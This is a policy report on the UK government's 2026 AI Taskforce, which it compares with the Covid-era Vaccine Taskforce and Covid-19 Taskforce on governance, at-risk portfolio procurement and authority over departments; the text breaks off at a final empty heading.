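# The UK's Covid-19 Taskforce as the Model for the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce

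## What was announced in July 2026, and which Covid body it copies

The AI Taskforce is a unit at the centre of the UK government. Its job is to direct the government's strategy on artificial intelligence (AI) and to bring AI into routine use across the public sector. Prime Minister Andy Burnham launched it on 24 July 2026. As its chair he chose Lord (Patrick) Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser who had resigned as science minister only days before. In the press release for the launch, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the government said it would learn from the Vaccines Taskforce, the unit that found and bought Covid-19 vaccines for the UK from 2020 onwards. (Official texts write both "Vaccine" and "Vaccines"; the body is the same.)

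The taskforce's broadest aim is to "transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity across the country". More narrowly, the Cabinet Office said its "fundamental purpose" was to direct and implement the AI strategy, and added that it would lead on AI adoption across the public sector. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests advanced AI models, moves into the same central office. A few well-placed people can write a strategy, but getting hospitals, job centres and tax offices to use AI every day depends on many managers who do not work for the taskforce.

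Several people have leading roles in the taskforce. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet, while Vallance chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. In August the government appointed a civil servant, Ollie Ilott, as director general to lead it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

### A new government and a new centre

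The AI Taskforce was part of a much larger reorganisation. Burnham spent his first full day in office, 21 July, changing how the government works, according to Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to 'rewire government'* (2026). That afternoon Angela Smith, the Leader of the House of Lords, announced an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC). It contains No. 10, the Cabinet Office teams that directly serve the Prime Minister and cabinet, a new "No. 10 North" for devolution and local growth, and the AI Taskforce. Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary, runs the office, and Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state, was to lead it politically.

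Markson (2026) reports in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* that a commission at the Institute for Government, a think tank, recommended such an office in 2024, before Burnham's government took power, as a way to strengthen the centre. Burnham put the AI Taskforce in this office, although the office's main purpose was not AI.

The same reorganisation abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was created in February 2023 and had been responsible for AI policy. Burnham dismissed its secretary of state, Liz Kendall, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. *Machinery of Government changes*, a government fact sheet of 22 July, describes how DSIT's responsibilities were divided. Science and innovation went to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Telecoms, online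 safety and the Government Digital Service went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and AISI went to the Cabinet Office.

This leaves responsibilities overlapping awkwardly. The Government Digital Service, now under the culture department, still has the job of modernising public services, while the AI Taskforce in the Cabinet Office takes on AI in those same services. The growth half of the taskforce's remit has a similar problem, because the new business department controls science funding and support for young firms to expand.

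Reactions to the upheaval were mixed. The Institute for Government had welcomed the OPMC but regretted the loss of DSIT, which it called "a department that made sense", because the 2023 reorganisation had brought related policy areas together. Times Higher Education's *Editor's note* (2026) complained that creating a department and scrapping it little more than three years later wastes a lot of time, although the clout and ability of ministers matter more. The AI Taskforce took over its policy area from a department that was being broken up, whereas the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020 grew up inside a working department with existing ties to the drug industry.

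### Two Covid taskforces

Computer Weekly's report on the launch, *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair*, describes the government's rethink on AI at the top as "taking best practices from the UK's Covid-19 Taskforce". Further down, it names the Vaccine Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office had. *Covid-19 taskforce called for a new national vaccine agency* (Wise, 2024), a report in the medical journal *BMJ* on a Vaccine Taskforce document, uses the same loose label in its headline. The label can mislead because the Cabinet Office also had a unit called the Covid-19 Taskforce, which did quite different work.

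The Covid-19 Taskforce operated from May 2020 to March 2022. Simon Case, then the permanent secretary at No. 10, introduced it to the heads of the other departments in a letter of 5 June 2020 (10 Downing Street, *COVID-19 Task Force*, 2020). He described it as a joint team of No. 10 and the Cabinet Office. Simon Ridley would lead the half that coordinated policy, and Tom Shinner would lead the half that tracked whether departments were carrying it out. The taskforce was created partly because officials in the two offices had quickly built separate Covid operations, and some of their work overlapped.

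*Corporate Witness Statement of Jessie Owen* (Owen, 2025) describes the Covid-19 Taskforce's work. It was written for the Covid-19 Inquiry, the statutory public inquiry chaired by Baroness Hallett. The Taskforce advised the Prime Minister on overall strategy and ran the two cabinet committees on the pandemic. It also combined health, economic and social data, much of it from other people's analysis. It grew from tens of staff to hundreds within six months. Vaccines and therapeutics were one of the eleven policy areas Owen lists, along with others such as borders, schools and local restrictions. Departments remained responsible for delivery.

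The Vaccine Taskforce had a narrower job and belonged to a different part of government, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). Alok Sharma, the Business Secretary, announced it on 17 April 2020. According to *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (Bingham, 2024), Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, set it three objectives: to secure vaccines for the UK, ensure that vaccines reached other countries fairly, and leave the UK better prepared for the next pandemic. It negotiated directly with vaccine makers and manufacturers, while ministers approved the large sums. By the end of 2020 more than 150 people worked on it. In June 2022 the government announced that it would close the unit and pass its functions to permanent bodies.

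The government soon copied the arrangement. In spring 2021 it set up an Antivirals Taskforce to find and buy drugs that people could take after infection. *Witness Statement of Alexandra Jones* (Jones, 2024) attributes this decision to the success of the taskforce model.

The government presents the AI Taskforce as a successor to the Vaccine Taskforce, which had to obtain products. But a good part of its published job description is closer to that of the Covid-19 Taskforce, which had to coordinate government. The AI Taskforce directs a strategy from the centre and pushes other organisations to act on it. It also sits in the Cabinet Office, as the Covid-19 Taskforce did and the Vaccine Taskforce did not. According to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, Ilott led the Covid-19 Taskforce's strategy team before he became a founding director of AISI. The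 government has never cited the Covid-19 Taskforce as its model, and the overlap in the two bodies' work is stronger evidence of a resemblance than one civil servant's career.

### Who led the Vaccine Taskforce

The July 2026 press release also misstates Vallance's role in the Vaccine Taskforce. The Cabinet Office wrote that he is best known for "his leadership of the Vaccines Taskforce" and for delivering the UK's vaccination programme. Computer Weekly repeated both claims almost word for word. Markson (2026) wrote in *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* that Vallance "spearheaded" the unit. Evidence to the Covid-19 Inquiry suggests that his role was different and more limited.

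The vaccines taskforce was Vallance's idea. He had run research and development at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline before becoming chief scientific adviser in 2018, and by March 2020 he was worried that vaccines were getting too little attention in an overloaded health department. He also thought officials might misread the problem. Vaccinating against a known disease is mostly a matter of buying and distributing doses, but there was no Covid vaccine to buy, so somebody also had to deal with research, trials and factories. On 21 March Steve Bates, who ran the BioIndustry Association, a trade body, asked Vallance whether a group of manufacturing experts could be connected to central government. Three days later Vallance messaged Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief adviser, on WhatsApp to ask him to support a vaccines taskforce. "It can't all just sit in DHSC", he wrote, meaning the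 Department of Health and Social Care, and Cummings agreed.

The Cabinet Secretary then placed the work in BEIS, where Jones, a civil servant, led the programme board. Vallance chaired a separate board of outside advisers from industry and universities. Bingham, a biotechnology investor who sat on that board, recalls that Vallance and Jonathan Van-Tam, the deputy chief medical officer, led the taskforce when it started. There is therefore some support for the claim that Vallance led the taskforce, but only for its first few weeks.

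By late April, universities were negotiating with manufacturers one by one, some with companies that planned to make the vaccine abroad, where another government might block exports. On 25 April Bingham proposed a central body to handle all the contracts, and Vallance agreed with the principle. Johnson chose her as chair on 5 May, and the government confirmed the appointment on 16 May. She served until December 2020, with Nick Elliott, from the Ministry of Defence, as director general in charge of the civil service side. Bingham and her deputy, Clive Dix, led the team that assessed the candidate vaccines and recommended which to buy. Dix then served as interim chair until June 2021. After Bingham's appointment, Vallance's role was, in Jones's words, "much reduced and limited to providing advice where requested".

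The government gave the same account in a December 2020 release, *Government's Vaccines Taskforce has worked decisively and at great pace*. The release credits Vallance with establishing the taskforce, and in it Johnson thanks the unit for its work "under Kate Bingham's leadership".

The second claim, about delivering the vaccination programme, is even less accurate. A former Health Secretary told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he thought of the programme in four parts: research by universities and companies, regulation by the medicines regulator, buying and manufacture by the Vaccine Taskforce, and deployment by the NHS. Neither Vallance nor Bingham ran deployment.

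Vallance's contribution still mattered. In the *2021 Kate Bingham Romanes Lecture*, Bingham called it "sheer good luck" that the government had a chief scientific adviser with a career in vaccines and drug development. Jones was asked whether the taskforce would have existed under a different adviser, and said she was not sure she could answer. But she warned against assuming that the next adviser will have the right background, since setting up such units is not part of the job.

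The correction changes what Vallance's 2026 appointment can show about the new unit. In 2020 he saw a gap, assembled a team to fill it, and made way for a full-time chair from the industry the team had to deal with, whereas in 2026 he is the chair. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Lord Patrick Vallance* describes a career in clinical medicine and pharmaceuticals, with a later spell as the government's National Technology Adviser. He has long experience of science and government, but his background matches AI less closely than it matched vaccines.

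### What the government said it was borrowing

The official comparison is a single clause saying that the AI Taskforce will learn from "models such as the Vaccines Taskforce", which according to the Cabinet Office showed that "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" can achieve extraordinary results. Markson reported that Narayan also said he would work with Vallance with "the urgency and importance of the Vaccines Taskforce".

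The announcement contains few commitments that anyone could be held to. Accountability to the Prime Minister is a definite arrangement, but a minister can profess urgency without changing any procedure. "Empowered" could mean that the unit may spend money without the usual delays, overrule a department, or hire outside the normal pay scales, but the Cabinet Office did not specify. The press release gives no budget or deadline. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, in which an earlier government launched an AI taskforce on the same model in 2023, was a little more exact, promising "the same agility and delegated authority" and an initial £100 million. Computer Weekly's summary line mentions "best practices" but does not list them.

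Before Bingham agreed to chair the Vaccine Taskforce in 2020, she gave the Health Secretary her conditions, which included a direct line to the Prime Minister, a place in BEIS with rapid decisions, a dedicated budget and a six-month term. Her letter of appointment largely reflected them. She also told Johnson that the unit would have to spend money before anyone knew which vaccine, if any, worked. The government has published no equivalent list for the AI Taskforce, so this report has to compare the two bodies one feature at a time, starting with the money that the Vaccine Taskforce was prepared to lose.

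## Buying several vaccines before any was known to work

By early December 2020 the UK government had agreed to pay vaccine makers £914 million in advance, under five contracts that it signed before the medicines regulator had approved any Covid vaccine. This is called buying at risk, which means paying before anyone knows whether a product works and accepting that some of the money may be lost. The £914 million figure comes from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), the public spending watchdog's report on the Vaccine Taskforce's first eight months.

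Waiting would have been expensive too. In its end-of-year report, the UK Vaccine Taskforce (2020) used an official forecast to put the economic cost of the pandemic at £20.8 billion a month. At that rate, the country lost £914 million, the total of the advance payments, in less than a day and a half. Vaccination could not have recovered all of that loss, but if it had recovered a tenth, a two-week delay would have cost more than losing every advance payment, without counting the deaths.

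### From 190 candidates to seven

Johnson's three objectives were broad, so in June 2020 Bingham wrote seven goals for the end of the year, with a page of measurable targets for each. The first was to buy rights to a diverse range of vaccines that could protect the people at highest risk by the first half of 2021. Others covered supply chains, clinical trials, plans for giving the vaccine, and the slower work of helping other countries and preparing for later pandemics.

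Nobody had developed a successful vaccine against a human coronavirus. In April 2020 Bingham asked the experts on Vallance's advisory board how likely any one candidate was to work. They put the chance at 15% for a vaccine already in human trials, and at 10% or less for one that was not. The taskforce's business case assumed between 5% and 10%, according to *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023), the government's assessment of the unit.

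The taskforce started from about 190 candidates around the world. It first dropped every vaccine that could not enter human trials in 2020, which left around 50. It narrowed these to 23 by looking at what kind of immune response each might produce and whether the company could deliver what it promised, then picked 12 for detailed checks. Dix (2025), in *First Witness Statement of Clive James Dix PhD*, says that for these checks his team met the companies, asked for their data and plans, and divided the assessment among specialists in manufacturing, laboratory results and human trials.

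The National Audit Office pointed out that the assessors did not score the candidates on a common numerical scale, which made it harder to see why one vaccine was chosen over another. Officials replied that ministers made decisions as information came in, and that nobody could compare different types of vaccine side by side in real time. Although that is a fair defence, it means anyone hoping to reuse the method can copy the criteria but not the weight given to each.

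Dix gives two cases in which his team advised against a purchase that already had support. One was a vaccine at Imperial College London, which the government had funded before his team existed. In June 2020 the team concluded that the vaccine was unlikely to succeed, partly because it had no multinational drug company behind it and no proper supply chain. The team recommended withdrawing the funding, and the trials later failed.

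The other case was the American company Moderna. By Dix's account, a contract was ready to sign, Johnson and the Treasury supported it, and Dix came under considerable pressure to agree. It would have committed several hundred million pounds, with no refund, for vaccines to be delivered in September 2020. Dix would not endorse it, because Moderna had limited manufacturing capacity and almost no presence in Europe, and he did not expect any doses before spring 2021. The government later bought a smaller quantity, which the NHS began using in April 2021. Moderna's vaccine became one of the most widely used in the world, but Dix's decision had depended on when it would arrive, not on whether it would work, and he was right about the timing.

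### Why the taskforce bought different types

The taskforce chose seven vaccines of four types. The Oxford-AstraZeneca and Janssen vaccines used a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions into human cells. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines delivered the instructions as messenger RNA (mRNA), without a carrier virus. The Novavax and Sanofi-GSK vaccines used a protein from the coronavirus, with an added ingredient to strengthen the immune response. The Valneva vaccine used the whole coronavirus, inactivated.

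Developers could make the carrier-virus and mRNA types quickly, but both were newer, and no regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine for any disease when Bingham took over in May 2020. The protein and whole-virus types took longer but had long safety records. Bingham and Dix bought some of each. They wanted more than one option for elderly people, whose immune systems respond less well to vaccines, and they thought a familiar type might appeal to people wary of a new one.

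The main reason for buying several vaccines was to raise the chance that at least one would work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government backs seven vaccines, each with a 20% chance of working, and they are varied enough that one's success or failure doesn't affect the others' chances. The chance that all seven fail is 0.8⁷, or about 21%, so the chance that at least one works is about 79%.

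Now suppose that all seven vaccines rely on the same untested idea, which has a 50% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, they all fail. If it is right, each has a 40% chance of working. Each vaccine's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 49% (a 50% chance that the idea is right, multiplied by a 97% chance that at least one of the seven then works). Buying more vaccines based on the same idea would hardly help, because the chance of at least one success could not rise above 50%.

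Each candidate's actual chance of success was below 20%, at 5% to 10%. If the candidates were independent, seven would have given a 30% to 52% chance of at least one success, and twelve would have given 46% to 72%. The taskforce originally planned to buy up to twelve, and cut this to nine in November 2020 as it learned more. In June 2020, the business department estimated the chance of developing a vaccine, delivering it on schedule and getting it into use at between 26% and 77%. The range was so wide mostly because so little was known.

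In slides from October 2020, the UK Vaccine Taskforce acknowledged that every vaccine it had chosen so far, except Valneva's, targeted the spike protein on the surface of the virus. It called this a significant "soft spot" that it could not avoid at the time. Buying different types of vaccine protected the country if a technology or a factory failed, but not if the spike was the wrong target. Valneva's vaccine was the only hedge against that, and it had not yet entered human trials in December.

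The spike proved a good target, and the regulator eventually approved all seven vaccines. If each vaccine had an independent 10% chance of success, the odds against this would have been about ten million to one. Two things probably explain the result. The experts' figures were too low for vaccines that had already passed a strict screening, and the vaccines' chances of success were linked. Shared risks make it more likely that all the vaccines succeed, and also that all fail. In the invented example, the chance that all seven work rises from about 1 in 78,000 to 1 in 1,200 once they depend on the same idea. The seven approvals are therefore weaker evidence of skilful selection than they seem.

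### Contracts, trials and factories

By 8 December 2020 the government had signed five contracts, for 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. It also had preliminary agreements with Janssen and Sanofi-GSK, which would bring the totals to 357 million doses and £3.7 billion. The table below combines the orders in the taskforce's end-of-year report with their later history from the government's 2023 review.

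| Vaccine | Type | Doses agreed by December 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | Carrier virus | 100 million | In use from January 2021; about half donated |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | 40 million | In use from December 2020; several further orders |
| Moderna | mRNA | 7 million | In use from April 2021; further orders |
| Janssen | Carrier virus | 30 million | Approved May 2021; order cut to 20 million, all donated |
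| Novavax | Protein | 60 million | Approved February 2022; order cut to 16 million at most |
| Sanofi-GSK | Protein | 60 million | Approved December 2022; order cut to 7.5 million |
| Valneva | Whole virus | 60 million | Government cancelled contract September 2021; approved April 2022 |

The UK ordered 357 million doses for a population of fewer than 70 million because any of the vaccines might have failed. The health department had told the taskforce to plan for 30 million people at risk, and most of the vaccines needed two doses, so covering that group would usually take 60 million doses. Five of the seven orders were each large enough to do so alone. Three were for exactly 60 million doses, Oxford-AstraZeneca's was for 100 million, and Janssen's was for 30 million because the company expected one dose per person to be enough. Several vaccines worked, which left the UK with a surplus,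 and by the end of June 2022 it had delivered 84.4 million doses to other countries.

The advance payments funded manufacturing and trials. If the regulator approved a vaccine, the payment counted towards the price of the doses. If it did not, one contract gave a full refund, two allowed the government to recover part of the money, and two gave nothing back. The government also took on risks not included in the £914 million. Every contract gave the company some protection against legal claims over side effects, and four of the five set no cap on what the taxpayer might have to pay. In return, four contracts gave the UK some form of priority over other buyers. The National Audit Office also found that the vaccines cost more than planned. The business department had expected to pay an average of £294 million for each, but the five contracts averaged about £580 million.

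The taskforce negotiated each deal separately because the companies needed different things. Small biotechnology firms generally wanted more cash up front, and more help with trials and production, than multinationals did. The UK was a small customer compared with the United States, Japan and the EU, so Bingham and her colleagues decided to compete by being the most helpful customer.

As part of that offer, the taskforce paid for a national register of volunteers for vaccine trials, which had more than 360,000 people by December 2020 and supported the Oxford-AstraZeneca and Novavax trials. It also funded Oxford's trials and shared the cost of one of Janssen's. Later it spent £19.3 million on COV-BOOST, a study that compared seven vaccines as a third dose. The results helped to shape the booster campaign of autumn 2021, which relied on the two mRNA vaccines. The NHS could use them because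 the taskforce had bought them as well as the Oxford vaccine.

The taskforce also bought factory capacity before any vaccine was known to work, with more mixed results. It paid for larger production tanks at an existing Oxford Biomedica plant, which later made the vaccine for about 76 million Oxford-AstraZeneca doses. It reserved a vial-filling line at Wockhardt's plant in Wales, which handled over 87 million doses. But £220 million of the £302 million that the government had committed to manufacturing by December 2020 went to two larger centres, in Essex and Oxfordshire, that the country did not end up needing for its Covid vaccines.

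### How much of the result was the taskforce's doing

The regulator approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, and the first patient received it six days later, less than eight months after Sharma announced the taskforce. Developing a vaccine and getting it to the public usually takes at least ten years. The Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on vaccines in April 2026 in Hallett's *Module 4 Report*. Her summary, *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, records that the UK began vaccinating before any other European country and gave about 132 million doses in 2021.

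In her statement, Hallett cites a study estimating that vaccination had saved almost 450,000 lives among people aged 25 or older in England, and over 25,000 in Scotland, by March 2023. She does not name the study or explain its method. The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) includes an earlier estimate by the UK Health Security Agency of up to 128,000 deaths averted by the end of September 2021. The two estimates cover different periods, so they do not conflict.

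Both numbers are estimates, because researchers cannot count deaths that were prevented. They model how many people would have died without vaccines and compare that with how many did die. The result depends heavily on their assumptions, such as whether the government would have imposed more lockdowns if there had been no vaccines.

Both estimates also measure the effect of the vaccines, and neither isolates the taskforce's contribution. Without the taskforce, the UK would still have had vaccines, as other European countries did, but probably later and in smaller quantities at first. The taskforce's contribution is the difference that the earlier and larger supply made.

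The Oxford vaccine relied heavily on earlier work. The government had supported Oxford's vaccine technology since 2016, and Dix says existing research on the related diseases SARS and MERS helped scientists design Covid vaccines. Before Bingham and Dix arrived, officials and Vallance's advisory board had decided to fund the Oxford vaccine and to help bring in AstraZeneca to develop it. Dix's team later checked the decision and recommended continuing.

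Pfizer and BioNTech developed their vaccine, and the taskforce's main contribution was to order it early. The UK struck its deal on 20 July 2020, two days before the United States and almost four months before the EU. This gave the UK an early claim on scarce doses and gave the NHS time to prepare for a vaccine that needed very cold storage. When people could start using the vaccine depended on the companies' trials and the regulator rather than on the order, and the taskforce took no part in the discussions between them. Vaccine companies also had their own reasons to hurry, since the commercial rewards were enormous, and many started production before they had government contracts.

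Hallett credits all of these, along with the country's existing clinical research system, the Vaccine Taskforce and the government's willingness to fund vaccines at risk. She recommends keeping that approach for the next pandemic. Her judgement and the auditors' carry more weight than praise from Bingham, Dix or the government's own review. The National Audit Office did not assess value for money in its 2020 report, but it later concluded that securing supply early had been crucial to the rollout, according to Civil Service World's *NAO lauds vaccine rollout but flags staff-fatigue concerns*. The government had spent £2.9 billion on buying vaccines by the end of October 2021.

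### What a portfolio would mean for AI

An AI portfolio on this model would consist of several solutions to the same problem. Suppose hospitals want software to draft discharge letters. The AI Taskforce could pay four suppliers to run pilots in different hospitals at the same time, agree in advance how to measure errors and staff time, and expand only the pilots that did well. It would risk money on connecting each system to hospital records and training staff to use it before anyone knew which systems were worth keeping.

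The four suppliers' products could all fail the hospitals for the same reason. If all four were built on the same AI model, a flaw in that model would affect every pilot, much as a wrong guess about the spike protein would have made nearly all the vaccines fail. A taskforce copying the method would therefore have to check which model each product uses as well as who sells it. Some shared risks would remain whatever it bought, such as patient records too disorganised for any software to use.

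The case for paying early is also weaker for AI. Vaccine makers needed money to start production before approval, whereas AI companies already have products on sale. A hospital can try one for a few months before signing a long contract.

When the Cabinet Office presented the Vaccine Taskforce as a model in July 2026, its comparison did not mention buying rival products for the same job. The government describes an older programme, the AI Exemplars, as a portfolio. This set of trial projects in different departments began in 2025. In June 2026, a month before the AI Taskforce was set up, the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) announced a move to a smaller number of large projects.

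The Vaccine Taskforce narrowed its list too, from 190 candidates to seven, but all seven were for the same disease. The Exemplars were spread across government, and a tool that works in a planning office cannot replace one that fails in a hospital. Fewer and larger projects will make each failure more serious, unless the government pays for competing systems within each project.

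## Authority from the centre

The people in charge of a hospital service have to agree before the AI Taskforce can run rival AI systems there or shut down one that does badly. The Vaccine Taskforce rarely needed such consent, because it dealt mostly with companies and few officials outside it had to change how they worked. The AI Taskforce is supposed to change daily practice in departments it does not run. Direct access to the Prime Minister could help, but only if his backing reaches those departments.

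### Bingham, Johnson and the business department

Bingham answered directly to Johnson, while BEIS, under Sharma, housed her unit and held its budget. She could therefore reach the Prime Minister without working in his office, and could draw on a department's staff and money. The health department's role was closer to that of a customer.

No. 10's backing mattered most at the start. A vaccine programme would have belonged to the health department by default. Once Cummings had backed Vallance's plan for a separate unit, Bingham had little need to give health officials orders.

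In the dispute over the Moderna contract, the pressure came from the Prime Minister's side. Johnson could have overruled Dix but did not. Dix is the source for this story and comes out of it well, so it may be a little too neat. If it is accurate, Johnson's willingness to accept a refusal mattered as much as the access he gave.

### How the Covid-19 Taskforce got departments to agree

The Covid-19 Taskforce had a harder job persuading others, and the government created it only after another arrangement had failed. In early 2020 ministers managed the pandemic through COBR, the emergency committee they normally use for short crises such as terrorist attacks. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making, describes what they tried next.

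On 16 March the government set up four groups of ministers, covering health, public services, the economy and international matters. Their remits overlapped, so they strayed into each other's work. Munira Mirza, who ran the No. 10 policy unit, worried that the health department could not cope. But Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, chaired the health group, which left little opportunity to examine his department's work on ventilators and protective equipment. Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister, agreed that there was a danger in "having a department mark its own homework".

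In May, Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, and Martin Reynolds, Johnson's principal private secretary, reviewed the arrangements. They recommended replacing the four groups with two cabinet committees and having a single Cabinet Office unit lead on strategy. That unit became the Covid-19 Taskforce. Johnson chaired the strategy committee, Covid-S. The operations committee, Covid-O, was usually chaired by Gove, who did not run any of the big departments whose work the committee checked.

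The Taskforce drew its authority from two committees, Covid-S and Covid-O, which could decide on behalf of the whole Cabinet. Its officials served as the committees' secretariat but could not themselves give orders to departments such as education or transport. Under collective responsibility, a minister who had argued against a decision in private had to support it in public.

Before a big decision, the Taskforce gathered evidence from departments and handled the government's requests to SAGE, its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. It set out the probable effects on health, the economy and society. Johnson then discussed the options with a small group that included Hancock, Gove, the Chancellor Rishi Sunak, Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer. The question went to a committee only after that discussion.

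Hallett found that the two committees worked better than the four groups had. Before the Taskforce existed, it was unclear which Cabinet Office team was responsible for supporting decisions, and Johnson did not get consistent advice from No. 10 and the Cabinet Office. No team had the job of weighing the health evidence against the economic and social evidence. In Hallett's view, the Taskforce fixed these problems and improved the Cabinet Office's relations with the Treasury.

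But the improvement took months. The Taskforce started work in late May 2020, yet the health department and the Treasury were still pushing for opposite policies that summer and autumn, first on easing restrictions and then on reimposing them. Alex Thomas, an expert witness to the Inquiry, said that the centre "was not clear or strong enough to impose coherence". Johnson often faced what looked like a straight choice between protecting health and the economy, although Hallett thought there were probably more nuanced options. When two departments disagree, officials at the centre can set out the options, but someone with authority over both departments has to decide.

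MacNamara, whose review had led to the Taskforce, also saw its drawbacks. Taskforce officials in effect argued for one course of action and took it to the committees for approval, which bypassed the usual Cabinet process. Civil servants and ministers from other departments had less chance to argue against it. For example, Covid-O decided on England's second lockdown, and the Cabinet learned of this only a few hours before the public announcement, when the media were already discussing it.

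Hallett concluded that Johnson might have found decisions easier and acted earlier if he had used his Cabinet as more than a formality. She still wants future governments to have a strategy group and an operations group in a long emergency, as long as the Cabinet takes a real part whenever there is time. The Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report* highlights the criticism that the Taskforce lacked diverse thinking and was closed to outside voices. The think tank also regretted that Hallett did not say more about how governments should organise themselves for long crises.

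*Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports Hallett's finding that No. 10 and the Cabinet Office struggled to recruit senior leaders because of their toxic culture. The AI Taskforce has to attract specialists to the same part of government, although under different leaders.

One of Hallett's conclusions supports Burnham's decision to bring AI into the centre. The health department led the whole pandemic response at first, under a standing arrangement that puts one department in charge of each type of emergency. She called that model "fatally flawed" for a crisis that affected every department. AI in public services also affects every department, and until July 2026 only DSIT was responsible for AI policy. But Hallett was writing about emergencies, when a Prime Minister will drop other business, whereas AI adoption will take years and has to compete for Burnham's attention.

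### Several people in charge of the AI Taskforce

Vallance has a direct line to Burnham. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office set out a second reporting line, under which the AI Taskforce as a unit reports to Romeo, the cabinet secretary, and to Narayan. The unit is based with Haigh in the OPMC, but the Cabinet Office did not explain whether she can direct its work.

Ilott is the senior civil servant in the unit. Civil Service World reported his appointment on 10 August. According to *Ollie Ilott*, an official biography from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that predates the reorganisation, he had been interim director general for AI since August 2025, responsible for AISI and "AI opportunities". Earlier he led the domestic affairs team in the Prime Minister's private office.

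Vallance and Ilott link the AI Taskforce to both Covid bodies. Ilott's experience leading the Covid-19 Taskforce's strategy team is probably more useful for getting agreement from departments, because this was that taskforce's main work.

| | Vaccine Taskforce, from May 2020 | Covid-19 Taskforce | AI Taskforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | BEIS | Cabinet Office, jointly with No. 10 | OPMC |
| Direct line to the Prime Minister | Kate Bingham, chair | The Taskforce's senior officials | Lord Vallance, chair |
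| Senior civil servants | Nick Elliott | Simon Ridley and Tom Shinner at first; James Bowler from October 2020; Ridley from July 2021 | Ollie Ilott, reporting to Antonia Romeo and the AI minister |
| Ministers | Alok Sharma, Business Secretary until January 2021 | Boris Johnson and Michael Gove, as committee chairs | Kanishka Narayan; Louise Haigh leads the OPMC |
| Main relationship with departments | Bought vaccines for the health department and NHS to use | Prepared decisions that bound them | Leads on AI adoption across them |

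Burnham also takes advice on AI from outside this structure. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both his adviser on AI and chief technology officer of AISI. She then stepped back to become vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government said it would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser, whose work will overlap with much of Vallance's.

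Parliament has one obvious person to question. Vallance is no longer a minister, and in September 2026 the chairs of two Commons committees with overlapping remits both wrote to Narayan about AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, sent her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), to him at both the Cabinet Office and the new business department. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked about regulation. Narayan (2026) replied to Byrne as a minister in the Cabinet Office alone.

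It is harder to say whom Burnham would hold responsible if few public services were routinely using AI in two years. Narayan leads the taskforce but does not control the departments. Ilott takes direction from both Narayan and Romeo. Vallance has the direct line, but he also chairs the Oxford to Cambridge Growth Corridor, a development partnership, and the Cabinet Office did not specify which decisions he can make.

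The Vaccine Taskforce also had several senior figures, but Bingham, who had written down what it should achieve by the end of the year, both led the work and had direct access to Johnson. The AI Taskforce splits those two roles. This could be useful, since a chair who does not run the unit can tell Burnham frankly when it is failing. Vallance would then be a check on the taskforce, and somebody else would have to answer for its results.

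### What the taskforce can make a department do

Suppose the AI Taskforce wants job centres to use a tool that summarises claimants' letters, and the Department for Work and Pensions would rather wait. Ilott can press his counterpart there, and Romeo can raise the matter with the department's top official. Narayan can speak to the Work and Pensions Secretary, but he is a minister of state, a rank below. None of them can order the department to use the tool, because the secretary of state is responsible for its services and budget.

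Vallance can take the disagreement to Burnham, who can insist and ultimately dismiss a minister. But no Prime Minister will do that over one piece of software, or have time to settle dozens of such arguments in person, so the taskforce needs a routine way to get decisions that departments will accept.

A new cabinet committee might provide one. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, that he would create an AI Cabinet Committee and chair it himself. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives its purpose as "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". The announcement did not give the committee's membership or powers, or explain what part the AI Taskforce would play.

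If the committee can decide for the whole Cabinet, as Covid-S and Covid-O could, and if the taskforce prepares its papers, Ilott's team will have much the same means of getting departments to act as his old unit had. With Burnham as chair, no department would be judging its own work. The taskforce went four months between its launch and this announcement without such a committee, which is a long time if nothing else was doing the committee's job. The government of 2020 tried the four ministerial groups, found them inadequate and replaced them in less than three months, although it was working in an emergency.

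The committee may be a poor place to discuss job centres, though. Burnham announced it in a statement mainly about the dangers of advanced AI, and those dangers could easily fill its agenda. In 2020 Johnson chaired the strategy committee and left most meetings of the delivery committee to Gove, who invited other ministers as the agenda required. Burnham has announced only one committee. Getting a tool into everyday use is delivery work, which a senior minister with more time might handle better than the Prime Minister.

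A cabinet committee also binds only ministers. Hospitals and councils have their own managers, who still have to train staff and fix records after Whitehall makes a decision.

### Duplication and disempowerment

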